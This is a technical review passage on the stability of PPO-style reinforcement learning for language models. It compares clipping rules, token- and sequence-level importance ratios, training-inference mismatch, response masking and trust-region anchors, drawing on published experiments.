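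With a σ of 2.3, outer-PPO moves the policy more than twice as far as PPO's own update, well past where the clip is meant to hold it. Raising ε isn't equivalent, because the optimiser would then follow an increasingly unreliable surrogate, whereas outer-PPO extends a direction computed closer to the old policy. The gains required a separate σ for each task, and no shared value gave a clear improvement. Even so, the gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that PPO must stay within the region set by the clip.

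### What the convergence theorems assume

Clipped objectives do have convergence theorems. *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021) and the later *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) start from the observation that, for one sample, the clipped objective equals a constant minus

|A| × max(0, ε − sign(A)(r − 1)).

PPO's clipped objective is the hinge loss used to train classifiers. A sample's loss is positive until its probability ratio has moved by ε in the right direction, and zero after that.

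The 2023 paper proves that a variant of clipped PPO with neural networks approaches the best possible policy, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T after T rounds. This guarantee applies to the best policy found so far, not necessarily the latest one. The variant first computes improved action probabilities and then fits a network to them, while PPO adjusts the weights directly. In this theory, the clipping range ε changes only the constant in front of the rate, though a constant can matter a great deal in a run of ordinary length.

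Wang and colleagues prove that, for their robot planner, the smallest squared gradient norm over K updates shrinks as 1/K. They assume exact expectations, a Gaussian with fixed covariance and, in the basic version, full maximisation of the clipped objective in every round. Their planning problem also involves no change in the distribution of visited states.

Tan and colleagues cite a broader guarantee of steady improvement from Kuba and colleagues' 2022 work on mirror learning, a framework that covers many policy updates. In mirror learning, each update maximises the average advantage minus a "drift" penalty, which is never negative and has zero value and zero slope at the old policy. Clipping fits this form because it amounts to subtracting whatever a sample would have gained beyond the band. In each state, keeping the old policy gives an objective of zero, so the maximiser's objective is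 at least zero. Its average advantage is therefore at least as large as the penalty, and so never negative. By the performance difference identity, the return can't fall.

The theorem's guarantee requires exact advantages and a policy that can be chosen freely in every state, and shared parameters rule out that free choice. In the toy problem, an exact maximiser of the clipped objective lowered the return in its second round. The theorem also allows a drift of zero, which means no penalty. It would therefore give the same guarantee without the clip, so it can't explain whatever clipping contributes in practice.

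### Separating the objective from the code

The most useful missing result is the performance of PPO with neither the clip nor the implementation additions. Engstrom and colleagues removed each separately but not both together, so we can't tell from their results how far one makes up for the other.

A proper test would run unclipped L, the clip, a KL penalty and SPO in one code base, each with and without the additions, and give every version the same tuning budget. It should report the score at every learning rate, not only at the best one. If the clip mainly lets PPO work at higher learning rates, the clipped and unclipped versions would reach about the same best score, but the unclipped version's score would collapse at a lower learning rate. If the clip also produces better updates, the clipped version would reach a higher best score.

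The test should include a second set of runs in which every version ends each round of updates at the same measured KL divergence. Any remaining difference would come from the direction of the update rather than its size.

Andrychowicz and colleagues' comparison of six objectives came closest to this design, but they left out unclipped L and the KL penalty. The main test would require 4,000 agents, to cover four objectives, with and without the additions, at five learning rates on five robots with 20 seeds each. This is quite feasible, since Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 30,000 agents in their study.

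## Does the approximation hold for long sequences and stale data in language models?

The evidence on clipping and implementation details comes mostly from simulated robots, whose data come from exactly the policy that each update starts from. In language-model training, a response can run to tens of thousands of tokens, each a separate decision, and the policy that generated it usually differs from the one in training, sometimes before the first gradient step. Researchers therefore disagree on a third point: whether an objective that is accurate only to first order can survive such long responses and such stale data. ("First-order" here describes the accuracy of the objective. The methods below all use first-order optimisers.)

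### One ratio per response or one per token

A language model usually earns a single reward R at the end of a response. Call the policy that generated the responses the sampler, and let rₜ be the probability ratio at token t, now measured against the sampler. For a response of T tokens, the return of a new policy π is exactly

J(π) = average over the sampler's responses of r₁r₂…r_T × R.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, use the same expansion as Tang and colleagues, with δ for r − 1:

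r₁r₂…r_T = 1 + Σ δₜ + products of two or more δ.

Dropping the products of the δₜ leaves the token-level objective, the average of (1 + Σ δₜ) R, which is the surrogate L again. Its gradient weights each token by only its own ratio, not by the product of all the ratios.

The table shows how well the sum approximates the product over 1,000 tokens.

| Ratios | Product | 1 plus the sum of the δ |
|---|---|---|
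| All 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| All 1.001 | 2.72 | 2 |
| Half 1.01, half 0.99 | 0.951 | 1 |
| Half 1.1, half 0.9 | 0.0066 | 1 |

In practice, ratios vary on both sides of 1, because their deviations from 1 in any state average to zero under the sampler. Because of this cancellation, deviations of 1% in both directions cause less error over 1,000 tokens than deviations of 0.1% in the same direction. But with deviations of 10%, split evenly between the two directions, the new policy is about 150 times less likely to produce the response, even though the deviations sum to zero and the first-order approximation therefore gives no change.

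Both weights average exactly 1 over the sampler's responses, so the gap between them causes an error in the return only to the extent that it correlates with the reward. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the gap between the two gradients for one response by a multiple of e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute log-ratios. This bound is pessimistic because it ignores cancellation. The factor e^D − 1 is 0.105 at D = 0.1 and 1.72 at D = 1.

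The token-level objective corrects for the change in each token's probability given the preceding text, but not for the change in the probability of that text. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives a two-token example. Suppose an update cuts the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.005, and the second token always follows the first under both policies. The second token's ratio is 1, so it keeps its full weight, although the new policy would reach it only a hundredth as often as the old policy did.

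### Two sources of mismatch

Most systems generate text with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Even with identical weights, the two give slightly different probabilities. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) attributes this to differences in numerical precision, low-level GPU code, and the order of additions, which affects rounding.

The other source is delay. Developers often split a large batch of responses into several updates, so the later updates use data from an older policy. Asynchronous systems go further and keep generating responses while training continues. Zheng and colleagues separate the two effects by factoring the ratio:

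new policy / sampler = (old policy in the training engine / sampler) × (new policy / old policy in the training engine).

In ordinary PPO, every ratio is 1 at the start of a round, so with exact advantages the first step follows the true policy gradient. When separate engines handle generation and training, the ratios differ from 1 before training changes any weights, so even the first step relies on the approximation. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual correction for the mismatch between engines also works token by token, so it too doesn't correct for the preceding text.

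Mixture-of-experts models make both problems worse. These models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts are chosen. Li and colleagues describe a token with probability 0.9 in the inference engine and 0.001 in the training engine, and warn of a ratio of about 900. By their definition, the ratio would be about 1/900. A ratio of 900 requires the training engine to give the token a much higher probability than the inference engine does. The sampler rarely picks such a token, but responses are long enough for it to happen.

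*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that even with a corrected ratio, training optimises the weights for the training engine, whereas users get responses from the inference engine. It argues for removing the mismatch at its source. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), using the FP16 number format in both engines greatly reduces the divergence, because the more common BF16 format rounds more coarsely and its errors build up as the response grows.

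Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model, refreshing the sampler's weights either after every update or after every eight. The benchmark score stayed near 0.30 with the shorter delay, but with the longer one it peaked near 0.34 before falling to about 0.14 by step 449, so the danger of stale data isn't obvious early in training.

### What kept training stable in the Qwen experiments

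Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested their account in December 2025 with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. The model trained on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Each update used 1,024 responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They deliberately made the mismatch large by running the inference engine at 8-bit precision and the training engine at 16-bit.

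The baseline algorithm, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with a group-average baseline, a ratio for each token and PPO-style clipping. Some runs added Routing Replay, which makes the training engine reuse an earlier choice of experts. The R2 version reuses the choice the training engine made under the old weights, and R3 reuses the inference engine's choice.

| Updates per batch | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
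| 1 | MiniRL | Stable, with the best score |
| 1 | Divided by response length | Stable, with a lower score |
| 1 | Without the engine correction | Rapid collapse |
| 1 | With R3 | No gain |
| 2 or 4 | Without clipping or without Routing Replay | Early collapse |
| 2 | With clipping and Routing Replay | R2 better than R3 |
| 4 or 8 | With clipping and Routing Replay | R3 better than R2, which became unstable when data were very stale |

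Zheng and colleagues conclude that only objectives that preserve the first-order match improve stability and performance. Training collapsed without the engine correction, which strongly supports this conclusion. Other results fit it less well. Dividing each response's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, breaks the match, but training stayed stable. R3 brought the two engines closer but gave no benefit with one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to Routing Replay also changing the policy being optimised, because it makes the model use experts it would not naturally have chosen.

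The experiments show that a token-level objective can train a large model on very long responses if other measures keep the new policy close to the sampler. Once training was stable, runs with fresh and stale data reached similar peak scores. No run included a second-order term or a product of ratios, so the experiments can't show whether a more accurate objective would do better.

### How the error bound grows with length

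The theory is much less encouraging. TRPO's penalty contained the square of 1/(1−γ), which is infinite without discounting. For a response of T tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues give the equivalent bound,

error ≤ 2T(T−1)α²,

where α is the largest total variation distance at any token. The two factors of T arise in the same way as TRPO's two factors of 1/(1−γ), with changes in the preceding text taking the place of changes in state visits.

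*FlashREINFORCE* gives a version of the bound that depends on accumulated drift. The error is at most twice the largest advantage times the square of the sum of the per-token total variation distances. If the largest advantage is 1, a distance of 0.0001 per token over 1,000 tokens gives a bound of 0.02. Multiplying either the distance or the length by ten raises the bound to 2, which exceeds any possible difference in return.

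Li and colleagues tighten the classical bound by treating the change in the preceding text more carefully. KL divergences add up from token to token, and total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the text's total variation grows at most with the square root of its length. Another version of the bound uses the divergence over the whole response, which can be small even if one token changes a lot. The table gives their results for 4,096 tokens and a largest KL divergence of 0.0001 at any token.

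| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 |
| Square-root growth in the text's drift | T^1.5 | 35 |
| KL divergence of the whole response (0.01) | T | 8.2 |
| Total variation of the whole response (0.05) | T | 4.1 |

The values in the last two rows grow in proportion to T only if the divergence over the whole response stays fixed as responses get longer, which it usually won't.

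Li and colleagues' bound gives no useful guarantee in this example, although it is 409 times tighter than the classical one and they call the result non-vacuous. The reward never exceeds 1, so the surrogate would have to predict a gain more than four times the largest possible reward to guarantee any improvement. A useful guarantee would require the policies to be closer. For instance, dividing both KL divergences by 100 would cut the bound in the third row to 0.08.

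### Masking whole responses

Li and colleagues use these bounds to build Trust Region Masking, an algorithm that computes the KL divergence between the sampler and the current policy at every token. If any token exceeds a limit, the algorithm excludes the entire response from the update. Curvature-aware selection drops only single tokens, but Li and colleagues drop the whole response because, they argue, one bad token makes the rest of it less reliable as evidence about the new policy.

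Masking responses that exceed the limit doesn't by itself make the bound apply. The theorem requires the limit to hold for every text the model could reach, in which case there would be nothing to mask. If any response exceeds the limit, the theorem doesn't apply. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend masking as a way to remove destructive updates and as a warning sign when it rejects too many responses.

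The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Training was less stable with PPO's clipping than with unclipped token ratios. Masking kept training stable with a limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence in a response, or 0.001 on the average. When these limits were doubled, neither kept training stable on its own, but using both did. The limit of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence in the numerical example, so the theorem does not explain why masking worked.

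Masking also rejects long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, masking rejects about 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

### Sequence-level ratios

A more direct response to long sequences is to stop using separate token ratios. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO, which gives the whole response a single ratio,

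s = (r₁r₂…r_T)^(1/T),

and clips the response as a unit. The ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it stays close to 1. The experiments used clipping limits of 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO.

GRPO's token-level ratios are noisy, particularly in mixture-of-experts models. In a 48-layer Qwen model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts that the same response activated. The GSPO paper also argues that GRPO's objective is ill-posed, because a token's ratio relies on a single sample from each next-token distribution. This second objection is weak because an importance weight is unbiased even with one sample per state, and the averaging happens over the batch. A December 2025 paper by the same lead author later derived the token-level objective as a legitimate first-order approximation.

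GSPO isn't a more accurate approximation to the return, either. The true correction is the product of the token ratios, and GSPO takes the T-th root of that product, s, which removes nearly all of the correction. When the new and old policies are the same, GSPO's gradient is identical to GRPO's, including the division by length. When they differ, the clipping limits on s are fixed, so the full product can change much more in long responses. It can range from 0.74 to 1.49 for 1,000 tokens, but from 0.05 to 55 for 10,000.

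On a 30-billion-parameter model with four updates per batch, Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO still learned faster than GRPO for the same computation and needed no Routing Replay, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found that removing GSPO's sequence-level weights but keeping the clipping left the learning curves almost unchanged. Within the clipping limits, s differs from 1 by at most 0.04%, so the weights could have had little effect, and the benefit must come from which responses GSPO leaves out.

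A method that corrects for the preceding text has to multiply the ratios without taking a root. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies them up to the current token, as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* does, but adds variance control and length-dependent clipping limits. It needs both because the product's variance grows quickly as the policies move apart. If each of 1,000 ratios is randomly 1.01 or 0.99, the full product has a variance of about 0.1. With ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, the variance is about 21,000. The correction is therefore easy to estimate when the policies are so close that it changes little, but impractical to estimate when they are far apart.

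Agents that use tools produce output in turns, so an algorithm can multiply the token ratios within each turn, a middle option between token-level ratios and a product over the whole sequence. This corrects for changes in the turn's text and keeps the product short. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves that token-level terms add a further penalty to the improvement bound for changes within the turn, and that the turn-level product avoids this penalty.

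### Rare and common tokens

Other researchers keep the token-level objective but change the rule that limits the update. PPO uses a fixed band on the ratio, which treats rare and common tokens very differently.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an update that raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and lowers another's from 0.99 to 0.80. The rare token's ratio is 100, far outside a clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2, although its probability rose by less than 0.01. The common token's probability fell by 0.19, but its ratio is 0.808, just inside the band.

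DPPO, published in February 2026, follows from this and limits the divergence between the two distributions instead. Computing the full divergence takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, |π − μ|, where μ is the sampler's probability. As in PPO, the rule blocks an update only if it would push the policy further from the sampler.

*Beyond Euclidean Clipping* proposes a compromise called RIPO. To second order, a sampled token with probability μ and ratio r contributes ½μ(r−1)² to the KL divergence. At a ratio of 1.2, that is 0.016 for a token with probability 0.8 and 0.0002 for one with probability 0.01. RIPO makes the band's width proportional to 1/√μ, so that each token can contribute up to the same amount. The table shows how far each rule lets a token's probability rise before removing the gradient.

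| Old probability | PPO, band of ±0.2 | RIPO, setting of 0.02 | DPPO, limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.0 |

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPPO's rule is equivalent to a ratio band of ±(limit/μ). With a limit of 0.2, this band is at least as wide as PPO's for every token, so DPPO would still allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. At that setting, DPPO fixes only the excessive restraint on rare tokens, which is half of the problem it describes.

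The experiments suggest that this half matters. Removing the clip for tokens with probability below 0.1 made a 1.7-billion-parameter model learn substantially faster. In five larger set-ups, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper limit, and remained stable where the other methods sometimes collapsed. In the mixture-of-experts runs, it outperformed even methods that used Routing Replay.

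To find which updates cause collapse, a smaller test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach perfect accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed despite a very low learning rate. To prevent this, it was enough to block updates from below-average responses on tokens whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. The collapse therefore came from a few extreme changes rather than from small errors adding up over thousands of tokens, which is evidence against blaming the first-order approximation in general.

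Yao and colleagues replace DPPO's cut-off with a smooth penalty, as SPO did for PPO's clip, and the objective again remains first-order.

Yang and colleagues propose a rule that does nearly the opposite of DPPO. It tightens the band for the 10% of tokens whose ratios are furthest from 1. Many of them will be rare tokens, for which DPPO loosens the band. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a rare token can have an enormous ratio even when its probability has changed little in absolute terms, but they defend the ratio as a practical sign of stale data. Combined with GSPO and R3, their rule scored 35.8% on a mathematics benchmark with a delay of one update and 34.8% with a delay of eight, so it seems to cope with delay.

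### The unified account of October 2026

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies most of these rules by which divergence they limit and how they estimate it from a sampled token. The estimate can leave out the token's probability, be weighted by it, or treat the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. PPO and GRPO limit total variation, estimated without the probability. DPPO also limits total variation but uses the two-outcome estimate. RIPO limits a squared-ratio divergence, weighted by the probability. DAPO's uneven band is roughly a limit on KL divergence, estimated without the probability.

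They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each rule, using eight updates per batch and responses of up to 20,000 tokens. The scores are averages over four mathematics and four programming benchmarks.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| GSPO | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| KL divergence, weighted by probability | 41.5 | 59.7 |

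Rules that take a token's probability into account clearly did better here, and changing the limit brought larger gains than GSPO's change to the ratio. The ranking among the best methods is less certain. According to Cai and colleagues' formulas, probability-weighted total variation is the same rule as DPPO, except that its limit is at most twice as large. That version scored 36.3 on mathematics, 2.7 points below DPPO, so a one-point gap between the top two methods means little.

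The comparison also changes the band's width along with its shape. Cai and colleagues matched the methods so that each band had a lower limit of 0.8 before weighting by probability. The weighting then widens the band for every token, so DPPO, RIPO and the winning KL rule were all at least as permissive as GRPO across the vocabulary. A GRPO run with a much wider fixed band would show how much of the gain comes from clipping less.

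### Which policy should anchor the trust region?

All of these limits measure distance from some earlier policy, and with stale data there is more than one candidate. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, observed that PPO's old policy does two jobs. It corrects for how the data arose, which requires the policy that collected them (the behaviour policy). It also controls how fast the policy changes, and for that any recent policy will do (the proximal policy). Their decoupled objective is the average of

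(proximal / behaviour) × min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) A),

where r is now the new policy's probability divided by the proximal policy's.

They tested it on 16 video games by holding back each batch of 65,536 steps for a fixed number of rounds. Using the recent policy for both jobs made training highly unstable after even a short delay, while using the behaviour policy for both slowed learning. The decoupled version lost little until the data were about eight rounds old. With very stale data, though, anchoring to the behaviour policy added useful stability.

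MiniRL follows the decoupled design, correcting with the sampler's probabilities but clipping relative to the old policy as recomputed by the training engine. *Rethinking the Trust Region* reports that this choice of anchor is a mistake. In its small test, MiniRL collapsed, and so did DPPO after a switch to the recomputed anchor. Anchoring to the sampler also saves about 25% of the training compute because it avoids the recomputation.

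Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.5, the training engine recomputes it as 0.3, and an update lowers it to 0.25. The ratio to the recomputed policy is 0.83, which is inside the usual clipping range, but the ratio to the sampler is 0.5, which is outside it. Clipping around the recomputed policy doesn't limit the gap between the engines, which kept growing in these runs.

Hilton and colleagues' experiments had delay but no separate engines, so both findings can be right. Using a recent policy as the anchor makes sense for controlling the speed of learning, while using the sampler makes sense for limiting the error in L, since the error bounds measure distance from the policy that collected the data. The conflict with the Qwen experiments, in which MiniRL stayed stable with Routing Replay, is harder to resolve because the models, data and numerical precision all differed.

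There are also practical reasons to prefer the sampler. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that an asynchronous system may no longer have the old version of the policy that the decoupled correction needs. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) anchors a KL penalty at the sampler and derives an update that needs no importance weights.

### Which remedies keep the first-order objective

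Most of the successful remedies leave the first-order objective alone and keep the policies closer together, or leave out the worst data.

| Remedy | Effect on the token-level objective |
|---|---|
| Matching the engines' numerics | Keeps it and reduces the mismatch |
| Routing Replay | Keeps its form but alters the policy under optimisation |
| DPPO, RIPO and smooth penalties | Keep it and change where updates stop |
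| Masking whole responses | Keeps it only if no response exceeds the limit |
| GSPO | Replaces it, without adding higher-order terms |
| Products within a turn | Add the interactions between tokens in that turn |
| Products over all preceding text | Add all the interactions that the first-order objective omits |

To decide whether to change the objective, researchers could train the same model separately with each of three objectives: token ratios, products over the preceding text, and the partial products that Siboni tested. Every version should use the same limit on divergence and stop each round at the same total KL divergence from the sampler. The runs should cover responses of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, with fresh data and with delays of several updates. A control with numerically identical engines would separate the effects of delay from those of rounding.

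If the omitted interactions are the main problem, the products should have a growing advantage as responses get longer, at least until their noise outweighs it. If the main problem is a few extreme tokens or numerical differences between the engines, better limits and matched numerics should close the gap at every length. Comparing the gain that L predicts with the actual gain would also help. For a reward of 0 or 1, detecting a gain of one percentage point at two standard errors takes about 20,000 responses from each policy, or roughly 20 of the batches the Qwen team used for a single update.
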